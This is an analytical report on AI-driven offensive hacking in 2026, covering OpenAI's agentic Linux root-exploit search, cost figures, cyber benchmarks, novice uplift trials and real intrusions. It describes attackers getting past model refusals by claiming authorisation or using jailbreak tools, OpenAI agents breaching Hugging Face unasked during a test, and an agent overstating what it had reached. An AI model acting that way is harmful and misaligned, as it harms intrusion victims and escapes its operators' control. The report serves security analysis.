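### OpenAI's run through the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran the largest test so far, setting groups of agents to search the latest Linux kernel for flaws that would let an ordinary user become root. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes the run. OpenAI did not name the model at first, but released it on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers as GPT-6 Cyber.

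The first agents picked out the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, because a flaw elsewhere would not serve this purpose. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, that left 5,034 pieces of code, about 7% of the kernel. A second group searched them and reported possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine, and a further group wrote exploits for the most promising ones.

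| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the agents reported | 2,308 |
| Flaws that they managed to trigger | 1,724 |
| Triggered flaws that could lead to root | 1,238 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents failed to trigger about a quarter of the flaws they had reported. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of these failures apparently came from the model's analysis being wrong. If so, the model did not invent most of the flaws it failed to trigger, and false alarms were much rarer than the companies had seen with earlier models.

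The third row, from Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. When a flaw looked able to give root, the agents produced a working exploit about 94% of the time, so in OpenAI's run, at least, writing the exploit was not the step where most attempts failed. This result is hard to compare with Mythos Preview's in April, because Carlini and colleagues reported only that it succeeded with more than half of its 40 flaws, and because OpenAI's agents had already triggered their flaws before they tried to exploit them.

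The test machines ran an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) stresses that the exploits do not let anyone into a machine from the internet. OpenAI's agents therefore did not break into Linux over the network, which Mythos Preview had also failed to do in April.

OpenAI's researchers closely examined 166 of the exploits and found ten techniques they had never seen before. The outside kernel specialists they consulted did not know the techniques either. Carlini and colleagues had argued in April that models mostly recombine known techniques. If OpenAI is right about the ten, models have begun to do more than recombine, but the company has kept the details secret for safety reasons.

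Nearly all of these numbers come from OpenAI, which was about to offer the same model to customers. TechRadar thought the report read like "guerilla marketing", and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* noted that others had verified little of it. The article also reported that only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The other 360 are still evidence of skill if the agents found them independently, but they add less to what attackers could already have learned elsewhere.

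Some of OpenAI's results have outside confirmation, though. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the kernel's developers with proposed fixes, so people with no interest in selling the model can check them. It also used GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox, and Mozilla, which develops the browser, classed 81 of the new flaws as high severity. OpenAI would have found it hard to exaggerate that result. The number of working Linux exploits is harder to confirm from outside, because a developer can receive a report about a flaw without seeing the exploit run.

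### What $1,280 per exploit means

The October run used $1,213,430 worth of API credits, which customers buy in advance to use OpenAI's models. That is an average of about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws, but it doesn't mean that anyone with $1,280 could now order a Linux exploit.

The figure is an average over a whole search, including money spent on code with no flaw and on leads that went nowhere. Spending $1,280 would cover roughly a thousandth of that search. That portion might contain two exploitable flaws or none, and the buyer would find out only afterwards. In the OpenBSD test, the run that found the flaw cost $50, but Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 on the whole search because it could not know in advance which run would succeed.

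The average covers the model's use, but not the wages of the engineers who designed the system or the researchers who reviewed its output. A beginner would need a working system like this one and access to the model, which OpenAI gives only to customers it has vetted. An exploit can also lose value quickly. The kernel's developers had fixed 61 of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished its analysis.

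A productive search can cost far less than $1.2 million. OpenAI also ran the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for exploits against a hardened Linux kernel with fewer exposed parts. That run took 112 hours, cost $32,936 and produced 21 root exploits, at an average of about $1,570 each, as well as 25 demonstrations of information leaks. The average was only slightly higher than in the larger search, even though the target was harder and the budget much smaller. A criminal group could raise $33,000, so money would not be its main obstacle.

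OpenAI compared its costs with the prizes for similar work. The hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux exploit of this kind. At those rates, the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, or 16 to 55 times what the run cost. OpenAI estimated that the 21 kernelCTF exploits would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them all.

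These sums are more useful as a rough measure of what the work used to cost than as a market value. A few thousand dollars of computing now replaces some of the labour for which organisers were willing to pay tens of thousands. Prizes are high because such exploits have been scarce, and kernelCTF had accepted only 26 of this type in 2026. An organiser that suddenly received hundreds of entries would run out of money or lower the prizes.

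The cost is also falling. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 root exploits for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO, or about $3,100 each. The October run cost less than half as much per exploit, even though developers had been fixing kernel flaws for three months. OpenAI expects better tools to reduce the cost further. An earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, produced only 24 such exploits in June. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a larger budget without knowing what OpenAI spent on the June attempt.

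### The work that people still did

OpenAI's engineers divided the search into stages, wrote the rules for each and provided machines on which the agents could safely test their exploits. People also reviewed every exploit, fix and severity rating before OpenAI reported anything to the kernel's developers. None of this work involved guiding an agent as it wrote an individual exploit, which used to take up most of an expert's time.

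In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one they were supposed to use. OpenAI considered this a serious error because a developer who receives the wrong explanation may repair the wrong code and leave the real flaw open. It then tightened the rules and added an independent check.

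Much of this reviewing would matter much less to an attacker, who wants root and does not care which flaw provides it. A defender has to sort through hundreds of findings, decide which are urgent and avoid wasting volunteers' time. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can use a test machine to check whether it works. The amount of human work in the October run is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker would need.

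Unreviewed AI output causes trouble for defenders. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that people have been sending the kernel's developers AI findings that mix real flaws with trivial and invented ones. Many of the senders may have been unable to tell which was which. Their mistakes do not prove that they would fail as attackers, because most of them probably never tried to build an exploit. Trying to build one would have exposed the invented flaws.

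Choosing goals is harder to leave to a model. When engineers from the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a system for testing software with random inputs, they set the objectives and refined the instructions. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the model then made useful decisions of its own about where to test next and which results to drop. The work took less than a day, compared with an estimated several weeks by hand. The engineers were specialists who knew what a good testing system looks like, so the example is better evidence that AI saves experts time than that it replaces them.

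Lee Jia Jie, the STAR Labs intern, worked more closely with his model on the Linux flaw CVE-2026-53264 and found his own judgement crucial. But OpenAI's agents wrote hundreds of local exploits without anyone in Lee's role, so it is difficult to treat his experience as a general limit on what models can do. He may have had a weaker model, a simpler set-up or a more difficult flaw. His case does show that in mid-2026 a capable person could still add a lot in at least one widely used way of working, where someone talks to a model about one problem at a time.

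It is less clear how much expertise the set-up requires. Anthropic's was simple, and its engineers without security training used it to get a working exploit. OpenAI's was more elaborate, and building it probably required knowledge of how security research is done. But such a system can be reused for other flaws and by other users. If an expert builds one and shares or sells it, a person without that knowledge could run it, just as people run hacking tools they could never have written. They would still need a model strong enough to do the work.

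### Benchmarks and whole networks

Many of the scores that companies publish for such models measure less than their names suggest. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on it in November 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. But in June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* had reported 39.5% for the even older GPT-5.5-Cyber. A newer specialised model is unlikely to be worse at its main task, so OpenAI probably changed the test or its conditions in between. Scores from the same announcement can be compared, but comparing June's score with November's would show little about progress.

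Anthropic's models were close behind in the middle of the year. On CyberGym, another test of skill with software vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% in June and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%. These scores are so high and so close that the benchmark is no longer much help in judging which company is ahead.

High scores can also reflect the age of the flaws in a test. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell to 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. People have had more time to write about older flaws, and the model may have learned from what they wrote. The newer flaws may also simply be harder. Either way, the lower score is the better guide to how a model would do with a flaw that became public last week. Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište* reports that GPT-6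 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on another new test, RemoteExploitBench, but the drop on ExploitBench is a good reason to treat that result with caution for now.

The testing firm Irregular avoids part of this problem by testing models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some of its FrontierCyber challenges require a model to discover a new vulnerability, and others require it to exploit a known one on a realistically configured system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. The table shows the results, along with those from two tests of longer attacks.

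| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% | GPT-6 Astra: 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | GPT-5.6 Sol: none | GPT-6 Astra: none |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7 of 10 runs |

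GPT-6 Astra improved a great deal but failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges and all of the elite ones. This is consistent with OpenAI's results on Linux because the two tests measure different things. The kernel run counted successes across an enormous amount of code, and the agents could drop a difficult flaw for an easier one. This is closer to the position of an attacker who would be satisfied with any machine. Irregular gives the model a particular objective on a particular system, which is closer to trying to get into a specific company.

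The Last Ones is a different type of test, a cyber range, in which a model has to work through a practice network. The UK's AI Security Institute designed it as a simulated 32-step attack. The model has to carry what it learns from one point to the next and recover from its own mistakes, which a person would otherwise have to do for it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, but the difference is large.

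In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, the attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so no expert chose the target or planned the route. Epoch AI argues that an attack like this by leading models with their safeguards disabled was foreseeable from earlier benchmark results. The incident is the clearest case so far of models breaking into a real company without an expert's direction. However, it involved many agents running at once inside OpenAI, with computing power and unrestricted models that a beginner would not have.

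## What controlled studies show about novices with AI help

Models working alone keep scoring higher on cybersecurity tests. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute said that two OpenAI models had completed a test simulating the network of a company that does sensitive research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Such tests don't measure what an untrained person could do with the same models, so researchers use uplift trials to measure that.

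### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers give all participants the same tasks but randomly choose who may use an AI model. The rest form the control group. In large groups, random assignment spreads skill, patience and motivation about evenly, so if the AI group does better, the model is probably the reason. If participants chose for themselves, the AI group would probably include more people who already knew how to use AI, which would bias the comparison.

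Researchers learn more when they use tasks of varying difficulty and record how far each participant got and how long it took. If everyone completes a task, or nobody does, the groups with and without AI help have the same completion rate, however much the model helped along the way.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines, distinguishes these trials, which measure how people perform with a model's help, from benchmarks, which score the model's own output on a fixed set of tests. The results can differ because a beginner may be unable to use an answer that would get a perfect score, and a skilled user may succeed with a model that would have failed alone. Some researchers also use the word "uplift" for benchmarks. Che and colleagues, for example, built theirs from eight attack tasks they considered within a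 novice's reach.

Trials of AI have some problems that trials of medicines mostly avoid. Someone in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. A developer may update the model halfway through. Small trials, a more familiar problem, can miss a real effect or give a badly wrong estimate of its size. The guidelines therefore set a strict standard for claiming a new effect: if AI made no difference, a result that extreme should occur by chance less than once in 200 trials. They also advise researchers to treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and user.

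### RAND's trial with chatbots

The most direct evidence about hacking comes from a trial that RAND ran for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cyber security. Half of them could use AI models as chatbots, and the other half worked without them. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for the harder exercises.

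The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges that covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions that led the participant through a complete attack.

AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a chain, whatever their skill level. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains with or without AI, so the chatbots of 2025 were not enough to get these people through a demanding attack. But when almost nobody finishes in either group, smaller benefits, such as getting halfway instead of nowhere, would not show up in the completion rate. RAND recommends that future studies focus on the bottlenecks in an attack, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful break-ins.

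On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. RAND calls this "limited evidence" that novices gain more, and notes that other studies have also found that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers.

A gain of this size can be compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. Suppose a trial had 40 novices in each group, and 12 finished without AI and 19 with it. The gain would be 17.5 points, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 38.5. Comparing the gains of two skill levels is harder still, because each gain has its own margin of error. RAND's gains of 18 and 5 points are a good reason to run a larger trial, but they are weak evidence that novices benefit more than technical people.

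Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some basic skills or enough motivation to continue. If that is right, the chatbots of 2025 mainly increased the number of people who could get started. RAND's advice that companies prepare for more persistent attackers fits this pattern.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not statistically significant either. They are also based only on participants who finished, so random assignment does less to ensure that the AI and control groups are comparable. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, the finishers in the AI group would be less skilled on average than those in the control group, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

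The models also refused some requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-ups. Models without such restrictions might have produced a larger uplift.

### The same exercises with agents

A few months later, AI could do these exercises almost by itself. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each exercise in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers intervened only to work around hung processes.

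In one case, a model used progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that if a company only partly repairs the damage from a break-in, the next one could be faster and cheaper. Such a head start also makes a run less useful as a measurement, because the run does not show how long the whole attack would have taken.

The RAND team concluded that novices can now do the same, but its follow-up differed from the trial in using newer models, an agent instead of chatbots, and RAND's researchers instead of novices. The follow-up showed that the agent needed little help from its operators. It did not measure how many novices would get the same result, because RAND recruited no new ones.

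The conclusion is still plausible, because a beginner could have written prompts like RAND's and left the rest to the agent. Spending more on computing can also replace some skill. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, researchers gave models different computing budgets for attacks on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, which required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator".

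A beginner could still fail where RAND's researchers succeeded. They might interrupt an agent that is making progress, give up after a refusal, or not realise that a process has hung. Practice exercises remove some other difficulties, because they have a definite answer and the user knows when they have found it. RAND could settle much of this by repeating its trial with new novices who use Claude Code instead of a chatbot.

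Trials that find little or no uplift can also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined transcripts from a 2025 trial in which AI had done little for novices in a biology laboratory. The models had often given the novices incorrect advice, while models from 2026 gave better answers. RAND's hacking trial used models of the same generation as the biology trial, so its result is poor evidence about what novices could do with current models, even if they used them only as chatbots.

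### What happens when people steer the model

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour student contest held by William & Mary, a US university. Most were undergraduates in computing subjects, and 17 had never entered such a contest before. The 17 challenges were new, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. All 41 participants had access to the same AI assistant, so the study had no control group and cannot measure uplift. The researchers instead analysed 2,299 messages to see how participants used the assistant.

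As the contest went on, many teams stopped using the assistant for small steps and gave it whole tasks. This worked better for people with more expertise, who included more technical detail in their requests. Novices wrote poorer prompts that led to errors, and some repeated their requests, hoping for a better answer. A few people with little or no security knowledge did better by using the assistant as a tutor. They quickly learned the concepts they were missing and solved challenges they otherwise could not have solved.

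Experience with AI seemed to make up for some missing security knowledge. Participants with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. However, the researchers counted people as experienced with AI if they reported having solved more than five security challenges with it. These participants had practised on very similar problems, so their advantage may have come as much from familiarity with hacking contests as from skill with AI. Only 19 of the 41 participants had that much experience, and only some of those had little security knowledge.

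Participants trusted AI less at the end of the study than at the start. They complained of flawed reasoning, invented details and code that didn't work. Autonomous agents did not have these problems on the same challenges, which suggests that some of the errors came from how people used the assistant.

Tang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent and model that worked without human help. The best one scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32. They conclude that people's prompts often limited the results more than the models' reasoning did.

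This supports RAND's view of novices, because a beginner who leaves an agent alone may do better than one who tries to direct it. But the results varied sharply between agent designs, and the researchers had chosen and set up all 12 combinations. A beginner would have to find a good agent or be given one.

### A contest with 1,078 teams

The largest comparison comes from *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and sells security training. In its three-day, 36-challenge contest in November 2025, 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams competed without them. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The company also compared the stronger teams in each group, and the table shows how the AI teams performed relative to human-only teams of similar rank.

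| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times as high | 1.4 times as fast |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times as high | 2.9 times as fast |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times as high | 4.1 times as fast |

The best teams therefore had the largest advantage in speed, while the advantage in challenges solved was largest when the comparison included weaker teams. The headline of IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) fits only the speed figures. According to the article, weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it and often got stuck in unproductive loops, although AI sometimes helped weak teams solve more challenges.

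Even the overall speed figure is uncertain. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that the AI teams were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box's figure may differ because it uses median times, which a few very slow teams would affect less than an average.

AI helped most with challenges of medium difficulty, where the solve rate was 3.89 times as high with AI as without it. On hard challenges, the ratio fell to 2.97. Every AI team failed on the same three challenges. The best human-only team solved all 36, compared with 32 for the best AI team. In late 2025, the best human experts still did better than AI teams on the hardest problems.

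These results are difficult to apply to novices. Teams chose whether to use AI, and those who could connect an agent to the contest platform probably knew more about computing than the typical human-only team. Hack The Box also ranked teams by their contest results without testing their skill beforehand, so a low-ranked AI team could have been a skilled team with a badly configured agent.

The 3.2 figure also makes the advantage look larger than other measures do. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged them, so a challenge that very few human-only teams solved could raise the average a lot. Many human-only teams may also have tried one challenge and left. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams had a solve rate of 27% and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

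Hack The Box argues that AI works best when trained people use it, but the company sells training and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a later Hack The Box brief, includes results from a 2026 contest for corporate security teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had agent accounts, but the company notes that this does not prove the agents caused their success. The best teams may have been quicker to adopt agents.

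### Beginners in a student contest

Results from younger and less experienced participants suggest a larger change. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of data from picoCTF, a hacking contest for students and independent learners run by Carnegie Mellon University. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years. Among teams from US middle and high schools, the proportion rose from about one in five to half in one year.

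No one assigned participants to use AI or recorded whether they did, so the study cannot measure uplift. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause because the change was so large and sudden. The median time before anyone solved a given hard challenge (meaning hard for students) fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to five minutes in 2026. Some participants used agents that submitted wrong answers faster than a person could have typed them. An easier set of hard challenges might also have contributed to the drop.

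The researchers worry that students can now get a solution they can't understand or check. That is a problem in education, but an attacker may not care as long as the exploit works.

### A student and some engineers

Two smaller pieces of evidence come from people with no background in hacking but plenty of experience with computers. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes how one computer science student at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria learned to hack with an AI agent over almost a year. She had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems and had taken one university course in security. The researchers compared her results on five challenges from a national contest with a survey of 29 people who had attempted that contest.

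The agent made it easier for the student to begin by giving her an overview of an unfamiliar field and some structure to follow. She also tried many strategies and spent little time on each. Because she was the only subject, the researchers ran no significance tests. She was also one of the two authors, and much of the evidence about her learning comes from her own notes. The study usefully describes how AI can help a technical person get started, but it cannot show how much AI would help others.

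The Anthropic engineers who got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight had given it a much harder task. We don't need a control group to see that people without security training would be very unlikely to write such an exploit in a night without AI. If the account by Carlini and colleagues is accurate, the strongest models can give at least some non-experts an exploit that used to require a specialist.

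The anecdote from Carlini and colleagues doesn't show how often engineers succeed, because they don't report how many engineers tried, how many attempts they made or how many failed. The engineers could have succeeded on most nights, or as rarely as the model did in Anthropic's open-source test, ten times in roughly 7,000, and the anecdote would be the same.

They were also skilled programmers who may have learned a lot about security informally, and they had a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public. Their experience is therefore better evidence about programmers than about beginners.

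### The missing trial on kernels

None of these studies tested novices on unknown kernel flaws, and no other trial published by early December 2026 appears to have done so. RAND's participants tried to exploit operating systems, but these were practice systems that contained vulnerabilities for them to find. Contest challenges also contain a deliberately placed flaw, so participants know there is one to find. Someone searching a real kernel may spend days on code that has no exploitable flaw.

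No newer hacking trial appears to have randomly assigned novices to work with or without an agent. The people in RAND's trial used chatbots from 2025, and its 2026 follow-up tested agents without novices. As a result, there is no measurement of how much the latest agents help an untrained person.

A kernel trial would be easy to analyse because hardly any novices would succeed without AI. The AI group's success rate would therefore nearly equal the uplift, and even a small trial could detect a large effect. If eight of 20 novices obtained a working exploit with AI and none of 20 did without it, the result would meet even the strict standard in the guidelines for such trials.

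Running the trial would be harder, because the models best at writing kernel exploits are available only to vetted users, and each success would give a novice a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed. A developer would therefore have to supervise the participants, keep the exploits on isolated machines and report the flaws. In the meantime, Anthropic could answer part of the question by publishing how many of its untrained engineers tried and how many failed.

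## How low-skilled attackers have used AI in real intrusions

No trial has measured how much AI agents help novices, so the closest evidence comes from criminals. Many of them now work through coding agents, which can log the user's requests, the commands the agent ran and the results. An investigator who obtains such a log can see what the attacker asked for and what the model worked out by itself.

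The known cases follow five routes. An attacker can deceive a hosted model about their purpose, use a model whose safeguards someone has removed, download a ready-made platform that directs agents through an attack, or use published exploits and fixes. They can also use AI to find a new flaw, which used to require the most skill. Many attackers combine routes.

### Hosted agents under false pretences

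In August 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used Claude Code to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations. The attacker pretended to be testing the victims' security under contract. According to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025), the agent carried out nearly every step. It searched for vulnerable systems, stole passwords, wrote malware and used the victims' financial records to decide how much ransom to demand.

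This attacker was probably not a beginner. Anthropic found that they had given the agent a written guide to their preferred methods, and someone who has preferred methods of attack has usually attacked before. The agent followed the guide but made many of the decisions itself.

The attacker in a case from June 2026 contributed much less. The owner of a hijacked server discovered the intrusion, copied the intruder's working files and gave them to security researchers at OALABS. The files held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* identifies the models as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were by then at least a generation behind the best models.

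The attacker often gave Claude only a target and a vague instruction. Claude then looked up which services the target exposed to the internet, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected the data. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that he "did not need to be an expert operator". He did have to claim he was authorised to test the companies' security. Across all his sessions, Claude refused nine times and Codex once.

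The attacker had not paid for the main agent, which belonged to a software developer whose server had been broken into in February. According to the logs, Claude had been used in that break-in too. The attacker's files included several other stolen copies of Claude, so he seems to have done this repeatedly.

The agent was less useful for making money. After each successful break-in, it wrote a report estimating the stolen data's value, but most of the refusals came at this stage. He eventually got a list of ideas, including extortion and selling the data. According to Help Net Security, there is no confirmation in the logs that he earned anything.

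He was also careless enough to ask Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name and education. The researchers believe he is a young man in Ethiopia. His carelessness is weak evidence that he lacked technical skill, because skilled people make such mistakes too. The amount of technical detail he left to the agent, session after session, is better evidence.

The security company CloudSEK described a similar operation in which someone sent orders to a group of agents through the messaging service Telegram. The agents carried out whole break-ins unattended and sent back stolen passwords, cryptocurrency wallet keys and income from mining cryptocurrency on victims' machines. This let the attacker make money without negotiating with victims or finding a buyer for stolen files.

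### BabidiGhost and agents without safeguards

The most detailed record of an unskilled attacker comes from SOCRadar, a company that tracks cyber threats. On 20 November 2026, it published a reconstruction of attacks by a French speaker who called himself BabidiGhost. He used an AI agent in which a set of tools suppressed the model's refusals. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* reports that BabidiGhost gave the agent 1,801 orders in misspelled French over nine days. The agent wrote the programs that searched for targets, broke into them and stole their data.

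ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* describes an attacker who could not find the files that his own agent had produced, which is better evidence of his low skill than his spelling. But he typed about 200 instructions a day, which suggests that he contributed persistence and a clear idea of what he wanted, mainly personal and bank details that he could sell or use for fraud.

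The agent went after more than 50 organisations and collections of data, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar examined 14 of them closely:

| Result | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| Breached | 2 |
| Partly breached | 3 |
| Resisted the attack | 4 |
| Searched for weaknesses only | 5 |

Excluding the five targets that the agent only searched, it got at least partly into five of the remaining nine. That proportion may not hold for the other targets, since SOCRadar had reasons to look closely at the ones where something had happened.

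None of the successful break-ins used a zero-day. The agent stole an insurer's customer database by exploiting a flaw in Metabase, a program for analysing company data. The flaw had been known since 2023, but nobody had installed the update that fixed it. The agent also took about 8.6 gigabytes of municipal files from a storage system that had a weak administrator password. Several other targets kept it out with ordinary precautions, such as a second login step or a list of approved internet addresses. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts.

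Exploits for the Metabase flaw were already public, so a script kiddie could have attacked the insurer without AI. The agent mainly helped with the work before and after the exploit. It found the exposed server, located the database passwords, copied the contents and installed a program to keep its access. When a defence blocked it, it rewrote its tools or changed its approach without waiting for instructions. A beginner with only a downloaded exploit would have had to learn to do all of this.

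SOCRadar first counted files from more than 13 Belgian municipalities. Five days after its report, the Flemish broadcaster VRT reported that the attacker had stolen the data of 1.2 million residents of 82 municipalities. 444's *Egy amatőr hacker 1,2 millió belga lakos adatait lopta el AI segítségével* (2026), a Hungarian account of VRT's report, explains that he never broke into the municipalities' own systems. The data came from one supplier's badly protected server, which held unencrypted files and did not separate customers' data. Most of the damage therefore came from a single break-in that required little skill.

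The Belgian security company Secutec, which also investigated, said that the stolen data was already on the dark web and that the attacker had been working for a client interested in Belgian data. If so, he had a buyer before he stole the data, apparently unlike the attacker in the OALABS case.

Secutec and SOCRadar sell protection against such attacks, but others have confirmed part of their account. The companies informed Belgium's national cyber security centre, and Sada El-Balad's *اختراق بيانات 1.2 مليون شخص باستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that several municipalities had begun to notify residents. This is good evidence that the theft happened, but the judgement that the thief had little skill still comes from the companies that read his logs.

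SOCRadar's follow-up, *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (27 November 2026), raised the count of Metabase servers the agent had taken over to 1,093 in four weeks. The nine days of logs therefore cover only part of the campaign. Some of these servers may have held nothing worth stealing, so the count measures the agent's reach better than the harm it did.

In September, SOCRadar had described a more skilled French-speaking group using the same model, agent and tools. Two months later, someone who could not have built such a system was using it. The skilled group's expertise was needed only once, to put the system together. This is the clearest real example of a non-expert running an attack system built by experts.

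The attack largely stopped on 14 November, when the company that supplied the model cancelled BabidiGhost's access. He had got rid of the model's refusals but still depended on someone else's servers to run it.

In another campaign, which the research group Malbear Labs named *Operation Snowball*, an AI agent without safeguards spent more than two weeks inside a European telecommunications company. It also targeted 13 organisations that used the company's data centre and cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an operator who wrote brief messages in Chinese and occasionally checked on progress. The agent got in through a flaw that the maker had fixed in August 2026, then used others from 2020 and 2013.

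The agent also tried to exploit an old, well-known Linux flaw that can give an ordinary account root access. Security software blocked the attempt, but the agent found another way to continue. It later reported that it had reached millions of patient records, but Malbear did not say whether it had confirmed this with the victims. Agents can be wrong about what they have achieved, so their claims need independent confirmation.

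The operator's short messages do not prove a lack of skill. The operator named the part of the network to attack, put three machines off limits and asked about particular flaws on the agent's list. A person who knows which machines to avoid probably understands something about networks, and an expert who trusts an agent would also write short messages.

### Ready-made attack platforms

BabidiGhost used a system from a criminal group, but attackers can also start with software intended for legitimate security testing. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out largely autonomous attacks in 2025. Less than a year later, Anthropic found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated. One reason is that anyone can download a public framework that supplies much of the structure the group had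 to build itself.

One such platform, Cairn, takes a target and an objective from the user and coordinates agents that investigate the target, search for weaknesses and try to break in. In October 2026, the security company NorForge reported finding more than 20 Cairn control panels that were open to the internet and probably in malicious use. The panels displayed the operators' targets and their agents' progress.

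One Chinese-speaking operator reportedly broke into more than 100 company websites, spending about $50 on model use for each. A single criminal could afford the roughly $5,000 needed for a hundred break-ins. These figures exclude the operator's time, the servers and whatever it took to learn the system.

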